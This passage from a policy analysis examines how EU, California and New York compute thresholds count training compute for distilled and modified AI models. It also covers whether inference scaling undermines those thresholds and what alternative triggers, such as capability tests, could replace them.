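This exclusion could even let a developer leave out some of its own reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 in stages. DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to its base model, DeepSeek-V3, to make R1-Zero. It then went back to the base model and began R1's training with more than 100,000 reasoning samples from R1-Zero. On a literal reading, R1-Zero is a teacher, so its reinforcement learning does not count towards R1. A developer might use 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training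 and 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. If it trained one model straight through, the total would exceed 10^25. If it instead applied the reinforcement learning to a copy of the base model and trained a fresh copy on the outputs, it could claim to be below that threshold. The general rule suggests that the reinforcement learning should count, since it plainly contributed to the final model's capabilities.

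For the lower threshold of 10^23, providers count only the computation that directly contributes to parameter updates, which excludes generating synthetic data. The 10^25 threshold uses a broader count, so a model can have two official totals. The narrower count is easier to work out, which helps the smaller firms that the lower threshold affects.

### When someone modifies a model

In the EU, any further training a provider does on its own model counts towards that model's total compute. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, and everything the provider does afterwards as work on the same model. A provider therefore cannot restart the count by releasing a new version, and if its model starts below 10^25 FLOP, it has to keep tracking the total after release.

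Under the one-third rule, a different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same additional data takes more computation in a larger model, so a fixed number would have treated small and large models differently. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the threshold is high because it is meant to leave most fine-tuning outside the rules. A company that exceeds it has to document only its own changes, but if the original posed systemic risk, the company also takes on the heavier duties for the modified model.

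Many modifiers won't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, they apply a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. This fallback is strict for the largest models. A company modifying a model trained with 10^26 operations could use 3.3 × 10^25 if it knew the original total, but only 3.3 × 10^24 if it didn't.

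The one-third rule also leaves a gap when the original model is below the threshold. Suppose the original provider used 9 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is over the threshold, but the modification is only 22 per cent of the original, so the second company is not a provider under the one-third rule. The original provider didn't do the extra training, so apparently nobody has to notify the Commission. However, the one-third rule is only indicative. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still treat the second company as the provider.

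California's rule is much shorter. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, reads this as a cumulative total and finds the same rule in New York. The California definition covers reinforcement learning but does not mention synthetic data, merged models or distillation. The developer in the opening example would know that its synthetic data count under the EU's rule, but it would have to guess whether they count under California's, and therefore whether it is a frontier developer there.

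California has no one-third rule either. Instead, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. On the natural reading, a start-up that fine-tunes a model someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations stays outside the law, because the other company used nearly all of the compute. But this also leaves a gap like the European one. If one firm trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and another adds 10^25, the result is a frontier model, although neither firm used enough compute to be a frontier developer.

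### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature at first tried to cover distilled models directly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE bill as introduced in March 2025, classed a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute, or if a developer produced it by distilling such a model. The bill defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

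The version that the legislature passed, as printed by the New York State Senate, added a minimum, so that a distilled model counted only if its own compute cost more than $5 million. It also redefined compute cost as the cost of the final training run alone. This was ambiguous when a developer distilled into an existing model, because the final run could be the pre-training of that model or just the short fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs, which might cost a thousand times less.

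The clause also had a narrower effect than its wording suggests, because the bill's duties applied only to large developers, defined as those that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a rival's frontier model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. In practice, the clause would mainly have made large developers apply their safety protocols to their own smaller models.

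New York then dropped its distillation clause. Governor Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 to align the Act with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The text of the amendment, from the New York State Senate, repeals the whole article that contained the clause and substitutes California's counting rule. Readers may still come across the old version, for example in a National Law Review commentary that devotes a section to it.

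### A distilled model in numbers

A model that DeepSeek released in January 2025 shows how little of this computation the rules pick up. The starting point was a model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion tokens of pre-training, so the standard estimate is

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) = 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

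DeepSeek fine-tuned this model on about 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning traces (step-by-step solutions) from R1, and published the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It collected the traces by generating many solutions and keeping the good ones. DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to judge answers that no fixed rule could check, according to *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models.

The cost of the fine-tuning depends on the length of the samples. Assume that they average 10,000 tokens, which makes 8 billion tokens in all, and that DeepSeek trained on them twice. The fine-tuning then took

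6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.6 × 10^10) = 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

For the generation, assume that DeepSeek kept one answer in ten, so that the teacher wrote 80 billion tokens. R1 uses 37 billion parameters on each token, like the V3 model it grew from, and writing takes 2 operations per parameter:

2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^10) = 5.9 × 10^21 FLOP

Together the two steps add about 0.3 per cent to the pre-training compute. Even if these assumptions are ten times too low, the steps add less than 3 per cent. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the resulting model still beat OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released four months earlier, on coding and mathematics tasks. DeepSeek also found that distillation gave a small model better results than applying the same reinforcement learning to it directly.

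Training the teacher took far more computation. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, not counting the reinforcement learning that turned it into R1. The table shows the total under each rule, first with this teacher and then with a hypothetical one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, assuming generation takes the same amount of computation.

| Counting rule | Total with DeepSeek's teacher | Total with the larger teacher | Result |
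|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^23: parameter updates only | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | Above the threshold |
| EU, 10^25: updates and data generation | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | Below the threshold |
| California and New York, 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | Below the threshold |
| RAISE bill as first passed | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | Not covered with either teacher |
| Teacher's training included (no current law) | 6.8 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^26 | Below 10^25 with DeepSeek's teacher, above every threshold with the larger one |

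The Commission asks providers to report their totals to two significant figures. At that precision the total is 3.5 × 10^24 with or without the distillation.

New York's clause would not have covered this model either. DeepSeek's teacher was too small to be a frontier model, and even with the larger teacher, the student would have cost well under the clause's $5 million minimum. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million for 10^25 operations, pre-training the student cost around $2.4 million and fine-tuning it about $2,000.

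The one-third rule also fails to cover DeepSeek's fine-tuning. The Commission expects a modification to change a model significantly once it uses a third of the original model's compute, which in this case is 1.2 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek's fine-tuning used nearly 400 times less than that, or less than a thousandth of the original compute. Under the rule, DeepSeek did not become the provider of the modified model, even though it had greatly improved the model's reasoning.

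### Whether to count the teacher's training

One argument for counting the teacher's training compute is that the student learned from traces that would not exist without it, so a total that leaves it out understates the computation behind the student. The current EU rule also makes a provider count the compute behind inherited parameters in full but not the compute used to train a teacher, with no obvious safety reason for the difference. A developer could exploit this by training a very large model, keeping it in-house and releasing only a distilled version with a modest total. In California, such a developer would still have to publish a safety framework if its revenue were high enough, but the smaller model would not need its own report.

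Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would put many small models over the thresholds. If the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, every student would cross every threshold, whatever its size. A university group that fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on a few thousand answers from a leading chatbot would have a frontier model under California's definition. A student's ability depends on its own size and how much it learned, and the teacher's compute doesn't measure either. Developers would also find it hard to tell in advance whether they will cross a threshold, since most companies that use a commercial model's outputs don't know how much compute went into it. And almost any new model has learned something from an older one, because so much text on the web is machine-written.

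Some lawyers believe that the EU counts the compute used to train a parent model toward the total for a model distilled from it. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says that a smaller variant is a general-purpose model if the larger original was one. This conflicts with the Commission's list of exclusions, which includes the training of parent models used in distillation. The mistake is understandable, because the guidelines elsewhere treat everything a provider does after pre-training as development of the same model, and they mention distillation in that passage.

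Adding the teacher's compute to the student's total is probably the wrong remedy, because the objection about small models is strong. New York's separate clause for distilled models was better in principle, because it depended on the student's capabilities as well as the teacher's compute. But its minimum was too high to cover cheap distillation, which is the kind that makes compute thresholds outdated.

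### Checking a reported total

A provider that expects to cross the EU's higher threshold must send the Commission its estimate and explain how it reached it. It must make the estimate before the large pre-training run begins, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross. The Commission accepts any method that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true total was 1.04 × 10^25, above the threshold. If a good-faith estimate falls between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could be on either side of the threshold.

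Providers can use the familiar formula based on the model's design or work from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's rated speed and the share of that speed the chips achieved. For one language model with a billion parameters, the Commission took the developer's published figure of 370,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s, assumed that the chips ran at half their rated speed, and estimated 6.5 × 10^23 operations. It made similar estimates for seven other small models, and these informed its choice of 10^23 as the lower threshold. The April 2025 draft had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the threshold after it dropped academic and non-profit research models from its examples.

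A regulator can check an estimate based on a model's design against one based on chip-hours. Suppose a provider uses the design to report 9 × 10^24 operations, and its cloud bills show 8 million H100-hours. At the chips' rated speed, those hours would give 2.8 × 10^25 operations, so the chips ran at about 32 per cent of that speed, which is believable. If the bills showed 20 million hours, the figure would be less than 13 per cent. Either the training was very inefficient or the company used most of the hours for something else, such as failed experiments, which don't count, or generating synthetic data, which does. To find out, the regulator would need a log of what each job was for.

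The hardware method can also give the wrong total. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. The Commission excludes this repeated work, although the chips still perform it. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 operations to the usual 6 for each parameter and token, so a hardware estimate that included it would be a third too high, which is more than the permitted error. Chips also run faster with less precise numbers, but the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision. A regulator therefore needs to know which number format the developer used to look up the right chip speed.

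The computation used to generate synthetic data is the hardest to verify. A developer may generate the data on the same machines that serve its customers, and only its own logs, not its cloud bills, can show which outputs were meant for training. A broader counting rule therefore makes a regulator rely on the developer's word for more of the total. California's legislature recognized part of this problem and required the state's Department of Technology to consider, when it reviews the definitions, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

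The Commission has the stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In California, developers must publish a report with each new frontier model that lists details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but they don't have to include its training compute. New York requires large developers to register, and Gluck's summary of the details they must provide doesn't include a compute total either.

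New York's bill, as introduced, came closer to a reporting duty. It would have required large developers to send the attorney general the total compute cost of their frontier models every year, along with an independent audit of their compliance. It also tied the maximum fine to that reported cost, at 5 per cent for a first violation and 15 per cent for later ones, which would have given developers a reason to report a low figure. The legislature removed the audit and the cost report before passing the bill, and replaced the percentages with fixed maximum fines.

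## Accounting for computation spent when a model is used

None of the thresholds counts inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model, unless the outputs go back into training. Even a complete and accurate training total therefore leaves out much of the computation behind a model's performance. The same model can solve much harder problems with more inference compute, and since late 2024 developers have built their leading products around this.

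### How extra computation improves an answer

At 2 operations per parameter for each token that a model reads or writes, an answer takes roughly

C = 2 × N × T

where N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters that took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, a 1,000-token answer takes 8 × 10^14 operations. If the model first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 8 × 10^16. The training total is the same in both cases.

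A model can spend the extra computation in sequence or in parallel, a distinction drawn by Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*. In sequence, the model works through a problem in written steps, which lets it divide up the task, notice mistakes and change its approach. In parallel, it makes many separate attempts, and a test, a majority vote or a second model selects one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

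1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one worked. Anyone can check a program by running it, but checking a design for a new drug takes months of laboratory work. More attempts don't help with a problem that the model never solves.

Search combines the two approaches by following several lines of reasoning, dropping the weak ones and extending the rest. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, is the classic case. According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the same trained model had a playing strength of 3,055 points without search, about the level of a professional, and 5,185 with search, far beyond any human.

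Agents, which are models that use software tools in a loop, can work for hours, and a customer can run many of them at once. Suppose 1,000 copies of the 400-billion-parameter model each write 50 tokens a second for ten hours. Together they use 1.4 × 10^21 operations, not counting those used to read text. That is a 25,000th of the model's training compute, so adding it to the training total would barely change the figure a regulator uses. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

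### Customers, internal use and training data

A regulator could look at the computation customers use on each task when they run a model, or at the total across all tasks. Only the amount per task affects what the model can do, since the total mostly reflects how popular it is. For a commercial model, the total usually ends up larger than the training compute. Ord estimates that this happens after about 10^10 answers for a model of GPT-4's size, but he assumes that training and output take the same computation per token. Training takes three times as many operations per token, so 3 × 10^10 is closer.

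Developers may spend far more inference compute per task internally than they offer to the public. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in the Epoch AI report *Trading off compute in training and inference*, expected companies to make their public models cheap to run and keep more capable, expensive versions for themselves or a few customers. Companies could use these versions to speed up their own AI research. A regulator that tested only the public product would then underestimate the developer's capabilities. Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether the EU's rules cover internal use. Ord believes that the duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP apply only once a developer places the model on the EU market, while Pistillo finds in a legal analysis that the AI Act covers internal use with narrow exceptions.

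In the EU, inference that produces training data counts toward the new model's training compute. This inference could matter most if developers learn to repeat the cycle of generating data and training on it. AlphaGo Zero improved by playing 25,000 games with search, training the model to imitate those stronger moves without search, and starting again with the improved model. Ord calculates that it went through about 1,160 rounds. If a developer did this with language models and trained a fresh model each time, the final model's total could omit all the earlier rounds, because the EU excludes the compute used to train the model that generates the data. In October 2025, Ord knew of no developer that had made the method work for language models, and he thought it might stall quickly.

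### The 2023 exchange rate

Villalobos and Atkinson studied how much inference can replace a given amount of training, across five techniques that included search, repeated sampling and step-by-step reasoning. They tested search on the board game Hex, using programs of different sizes and varying how many moves each one examined. Among weaker programs, examining about 40 times as many moves made up for a tenfold cut in training compute. As play approached perfection, the exchange became more favourable and then disappeared, because no amount of training could replace search altogether. They tested repeated sampling on AlphaCode, a DeepMind model that writes programs, and found that about 30 times more inference made up for a tenfold cut in training compute.

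From these cases they estimated what was possible with the language models of the time. Their ranges depend heavily on the task, as the table shows for a model trained with 10^24 operations.

| Type of task | Extra inference that still helps | Training compute it replaces | Performance comparable to a model trained with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts | 10 to 100× | About 10× | 10^25 |
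| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or divide into easier parts | 100 to 1,000× | About 100× | 10^26 |
| Tasks with solutions that are cheap to check, such as coding and formal proofs | 100,000 to 1,000,000× | 1,000 to 10,000× | 10^27 to 10^28 |

Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest gains only in coding and formal mathematics. They also warned that combining techniques usually gives less than the sum of their separate gains, because several of them work in the same way.

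These estimates are now history, since they predate the models that developers train specifically to reason at length. They still matter because later authors built on them. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay he published before the GovAI report, drew on this study and one earlier paper for a rule of thumb:

log(effective compute) = log(training compute) + 0.7 × log(inference multiple)

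The logarithms are to base 10, and the inference multiple is the computation the model uses per task divided by the usual amount. For a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference, the right-hand side is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model would perform like one trained with 6 × 10^26 operations, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Its training compute would exceed only the EU's lower threshold, but it would perform like a model above all the thresholds.

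The result depends heavily on the 0.7 figure. Ord's later report gives a range instead, with each tenfold increase in inference worth a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training. That puts the same model anywhere between 8 × 10^25 and 10^28. The formula also has no ceiling, although Ord notes that gains often level off after inference has grown a few hundred- or thousandfold. By the 2023 estimates, the 10,000-fold increase comes near Ord's result only for tasks whose solutions are easy to check. On most language tasks, nearly all of the added inference would be wasted, and the model would perform like one trained with about 10^25.

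### What current reasoning models show

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the exchange rate on recent models. He combined published test results with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, grouped the models by training compute and number of output tokens, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300.

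Ruiloba Portilla reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the two token counts differ only 14-fold. The difference in computation is probably smaller still, because a model trained with less compute usually has fewer parameters and so uses fewer operations per token. If the smaller models had a third as many parameters, they would need only about five times as much computation to match the larger ones. On this test, substituting inference for training may therefore take less computation than he suggests.

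His other results are more reassuring for compute thresholds. Scores levelled off in every half-year of releases he examined, and models with more training compute did better at any given number of tokens. Top scores required a lot of both. He found no consistent change over time in how much each extra token helps, although the best-scoring models on most tests used more and more tokens.

The amount of extra inference compute needed to make up for less training compute still varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much from each additional token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, an easier test of using tools, the smaller model gained more. Extra inference seems to help a smaller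 model catch up on tasks it can already partly do, and to help much less on the hard tasks that worry regulators.

This evidence is limited because most of the tests cover science and mathematics, few models fall into each group, and the training compute figures for most closed models are outsiders' estimates. The analysis also covers only single runs, so it leaves out repeated sampling with selection, which produced the largest gains in the 2023 study.

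### Whether the cost of inference protects the threshold

A common argument is that nobody will get around a training threshold by using more computation at inference, because the extra computation is needed every time the model is used. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) raise this objection to their own proposal to count inference. If each task takes 100 times more computation, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many tasks, whereas a developer that trains a better model does the extra training only once.

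How well the reply works depends on how many answers someone needs. Training a model with 90 billion parameters on 1.85 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 operations. An ordinary 1,000-token answer from that model takes 1.8 × 10^14 operations, and one that uses 10,000 times as much computation takes 1.8 × 10^18. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million for 10^25 operations, the second answer costs about $1.30. A company giving a billion such answers a day would spend over a billion dollars daily, while someone who needed only a hundred would spend about $130. Real costs would be several times higher, because chips run less efficiently when generating text than in training, but the hundred answers would still cost a tiny fraction of the $700 million needed to train a model with 10^27 operations at the same price.

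Mass-market products therefore probably won't rely on extreme amounts of inference, because of the cost. But cost does little to stop a person who wants help with one attack. Ord likewise argues that more models can reach the dangerous level when misuse requires only a few answers.

The levelling-off is the stronger protection for those few answers, but how strong depends on the danger. An attacker looking for a flaw in software can test each attempt on a private copy, so the task is close to the last row of the table. Someone trying to make a pathogen can't test attempts as easily. A training threshold is therefore likely to lose its usefulness against cyberattacks sooner than against biological weapons.

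### From "break" to "complicate"

Ord has softened his view. In his original essay he wrote that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach of training-compute thresholds". In his GovAI report from October 2025, he keeps the example of the model trained with 10^24 operations but concludes that inference scaling complicates thresholds and need not end them. Models with a lot of training compute benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable models will probably still be above the threshold. This argument supports using a threshold to find the leading models, but not in a law aimed at a fixed level of harm, because, as Ord accepts, models below the threshold can become more capable.

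Ruiloba Portilla also thinks that customers' use of inference is a weaker threat than Ord first suggested, and he worries more about inference used to produce training data. He found that developers are making models smaller relative to their training compute, so generating data takes less compute. But public data can't show whether anyone is repeatedly generating data and training on it, as was done with AlphaGo Zero.

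*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of which controls on inference are technically feasible, is the most critical of the three. It treats a training threshold as a useful first screen that cannot govern what happens after training. It reviews the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary code, and finds that none imposes a duty on inference, but it leaves out the US state laws and South Korea's decree.

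Inference compute can still affect what a developer must do once its model is above a threshold. According to Ord, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess risk. But that requirement doesn't apply to a model below the threshold that becomes dangerous only when run with a lot of inference compute.

### Lowering the training threshold

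The simplest remedy is to assume that someone will run a model with as much inference as is useful, and to lower the training threshold to account for the capability this adds. Ord suggests keeping the threshold of 10^26 operations for models in general and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models post-trained to use a lot of inference. A developer can work out which threshold applies before training begins.

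Most major developers now train their models to reason, so the extra condition would exempt few leading models and the threshold would in practice be 10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations with models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 with models above 10^24. Lowering the threshold tenfold would not have overwhelmed a regulator that asked only for notification and tests, though the numbers are certainly higher now.

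A regulator could make the condition more precise by counting post-training compute separately. MIRI does this in its proposed international agreement, which would prohibit post-training runs above 10^23 operations. However, fine-tuning can add important abilities while staying well under this limit. By the estimate in the previous section, DeepSeek taught its distilled 32-billion-parameter model to reason with only about 3 × 10^21 operations of fine-tuning.

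No practical cut to the threshold would be large enough for every task, either. A tenfold cut covers most language tasks, but by the 2023 estimates, the EU would have to lower its threshold from 10^25 to between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP to cover coding. Pistillo and Villalobos note that hundreds of models already exceed 10^23, so a threshold that low would capture at least that many. A regulator that has already lowered the threshold to account for better methods shouldn't also subtract the full inference gain, because efficiency estimates such as Scher's include some of the benefit of longer reasoning.

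### Combining training and inference in one score

Ord's formula could serve as a legal test, with a model covered once its effective compute passes 10^25 or 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos propose something similar: convert any inference above the normal amount into the training compute it replaces, and add it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses 10^11 per request, and its developer raises this to 10^15. They treat the extra inference as worth a hundredfold increase in training, which gives 10^26. (They call it a rise of three orders of magnitude, though it is four.)

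Ord's formula would give 6 × 10^26 for the same model, so the result depends heavily on the exchange rate written into the law. No single rate is right for both coding and general writing. The legislature would also have to define the normal amount of inference, which is difficult for a model that always reasons before it answers.

The bigger problem is that the amount of inference depends on what customers do after release. A model could cross the threshold because one customer chose a higher reasoning setting. Ord objects that a rule that counts inference would regulate dangerous uses instead of dangerous models. A legislature could avoid this by scoring each model at the highest reasoning setting its provider sells, which the provider knows before release. A customer could still split a large job into thousands of small requests. And once a model's parameters are public, nobody can measure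 how much inference its users run.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, suggests counting all the computation used in both developing and deploying a model. This avoids the exchange rate, but the total is a poor measure of capability because it grows with use. The 90-billion-parameter model described above, giving a billion ordinary answers a day, would pass 10^25 operations in about 50 days without becoming any more capable.

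### Duties on large deployments

Another option is to leave the model's threshold alone and put duties on heavy use. Caputo would have cloud companies watch for customers whose inference on a model goes well beyond the compute used to train it, and tell the regulator about any who lack authorisation. He accepts that this would be intrusive, because someone would have to find out what the computation was for. He also recognises that dangerous uses might not need unusual amounts of computation. The worked example supports that doubt. A customer would have to buy more than 500,000 of the $1.30 answers before their inference matched the training compute of 10^24, so the person who wanted a hundred would not be reported.

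The measurements needed to account for inference are already available. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service all meter tokens for each request, count reasoning tokens separately and link requests to an account. A provider could therefore report the heaviest jobs each month from its billing records. None of these services can yet measure the energy used by each request, which would offer an independent check.

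Ansari's ratings measure only whether the technology exists, and he assigned them himself. A second rater checked seven of the 20, agreed on five and was more cautious on the other two. None of the 20 is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The ratings cover only commercial services, so they don't apply to people who run open-weight models on their own machines. Monitoring individual requests also raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs, because it can reveal what people ask.

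Reporting heavy use could still give a regulator early warning about large groups of AI agents, which need a lot of computation for a long time. For that purpose, the trigger should be the amount of inference computation one customer uses on one job, because a total across all users would mostly identify popular chatbots.

### Testing at a stated inference budget

The remaining remedy is to measure what a model can do when the tester uses a specified amount of inference compute. A test result is hard to interpret without that amount, because a model that fails a task in one short attempt may succeed with a hundred long ones. A regulator should therefore require the developer to report the number of tokens per attempt, the number of attempts, how the developer selected the answer, and which tools the model could use. The regulator should also ask for results at several amounts of inference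 compute. If the score is still rising at the largest amount, the test has not reached the limit of the model's ability.

Such a test doesn't need an exchange rate, since it directly measures how inference affects each danger. The developer or an outside evaluator can run it after training and before release. It is also affordable. At the price used above, 1,000 tasks at 10,000 times the normal inference would cost about $1,300 for the 90-billion-parameter model, compared with $700,000 to train it. Villalobos and Atkinson also argued that expensive tests today show what cheap models will be able to do later.

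The budget itself would need regular updating. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis index falls at a median rate of 73-fold a year. The rate is 27-fold in an average that gives more weight to better-measured score levels and leaves out one distorted by an early reasoning model. At those rates, a result that costs $10,000 this year would cost about $140 to $370 next year. A budget fixed in tokens would soon fall behind what an attacker could afford. A regulator could instead set the budget in money, based on what a plausible attacker would spend, and work out each year how much inference that buys.

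Testing still requires a rule for choosing which models to test, so it fits the two-step design that Heim and Koessler recommend, with a training compute threshold low enough to include models trained with 10^24 operations. The developer would also have to repeat the test after release if, for example, it raised the maximum reasoning budget it sells or outsiders found a much better way to run the model as an agent.

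## Choosing a new trigger

A legislature with an outdated threshold has five main options. It can lower the number, raise it, tie it to the largest current training run, add a test of what models can do, or stop using training compute altogether. LawAI, a think tank that works on law and AI, suggests judging a definition by how well it tracks risk, how hard it is to circumvent, and how clear and flexible it is. A capability test generally tracks risk much better than a number such as 10^26 but is much less clear, so the choice of trigger largely depends on how much clarity the legislature will give up to track risk more closely.

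### Lowering or raising the number

If a law targets a fixed danger, lowering its compute threshold makes up for better training methods. This requires no new definitions, and it would also cover models that leading companies train with less compute than the US states' threshold, including, by McCandlish's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

The drawback of a lower threshold is that it applies to every kind of model, including kinds that raise no concern. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), an article by the law firm Cravath, points out that models trained on images and audio as well as text can need more operations for each piece of data. They may therefore reach a given total sooner without being more dangerous. A legislature can avoid some of this problem by lowering the threshold for one danger only. Executive Order 14110 had a general threshold of 10^26 and a separate one of 10^23 for models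 using biological sequence data, as Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) recounts. This approach works for specialised biology models, but not for a general chatbot that has learned dangerous biology from ordinary text.

The best reason to raise the threshold is that regulators have limited staff. If hundreds of models cross it, few will get close attention. Cohere, itself an AI developer, warns that regulators could be overwhelmed and developers could lose room to innovate. If a law is meant to cover only the most advanced models, its threshold would also need to rise as those models use more training compute.

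Raising the compute threshold exempts models that the law used to cover, including the biggest companies' more efficient ones, which are likely to be the most capable for their size. A legislature that mainly wants to spare small firms can instead exempt them by revenue. Raising the threshold is therefore hard to defend unless tests have shown that the newly exempt models are harmless.

### Tying the threshold to the largest run

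A relative threshold is a line set in relation to the largest current training run. The simplest version is

T = f × M

where M is the compute of the largest run so far and f is a fraction written into the law. If f is 10 per cent and the largest run took 10^27 operations, the threshold is 10^26. If the largest run then grows 4.1-fold in a year, the threshold rises to 4.1 × 10^26 without any amendment. The legislature makes its decision once, and the law keeps applying to roughly the same part of the industry.

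To use the formula, a regulator has to know M, which few developers disclose. Developers also need to know the threshold, T, before they plan a run, so the regulator would have to publish it in advance, perhaps once a year. If the compute used in the largest run grows 4.1-fold over that year, a threshold that starts at 10 per cent of the largest run ends at about 2.4 per cent.

One unusual run could also move the threshold for everyone. If a company trained a model with 10^28 operations, perhaps wastefully, T would jump from 10^26 to 10^27, and the law would no longer cover models in between. A median would be more stable. Suppose the five leading developers' largest runs took 10^28, 10^27, 8 × 10^26, 5 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations. The median is 8 × 10^26, so the threshold would be 8 × 10^25 however large the biggest run was.

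A relative threshold suits a law meant to follow the frontier, but if a law targets a fixed level of harm, the threshold will rise with frontier training compute when it should fall.

In *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, Van der Geest (2025), who works on digital policy at the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, proposes comparing models by performance instead of training compute. Regulators would compare each new model with the best current performers, separately for text, images and other types, so they would not have to keep revising a fixed number. This would cover an efficient leading model that a compute threshold misses. But nobody can make the comparison before training, and it has the same problem with fixed harms, because models that fall behind the best can still do everything they could do before.

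### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A capability trigger covers any model that can do certain things in tests, whatever its training compute. To write one, a regulator has to name a danger, choose tasks that represent it, set the score that activates the trigger and specify the test conditions, including the inference budget. A trigger for cyberattacks might cover any model that breaks into at least 50 of 100 unfamiliar test systems, using standard hacking tools and $1,000 of inference per system.

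A capability test measures what lawmakers care about. Better algorithms, distillation and longer reasoning all show up in the score, so nobody has to estimate how much compute each one replaces. Senator Warner's proposed Secure AI Act defines a frontier model by capability instead of a fixed amount of compute, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The definition includes systems that combine several models, which a compute total for each model could miss. The bill would give the federal government mandatory access to these models, but developers would not need its approval to release them. This approach is somewhat circular, since someone has to test a model first to find out whether the government is entitled to access it.

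A developer can test saved copies of a model partway through training, but the results are more informative after post-training, when the model has learned to use tools and reason at length. By then, the developer has been storing valuable parameters for weeks or months, and its staff may have started using the model internally. If the developer's security duties depend on the test result, a thief could take the parameters before those duties begin.

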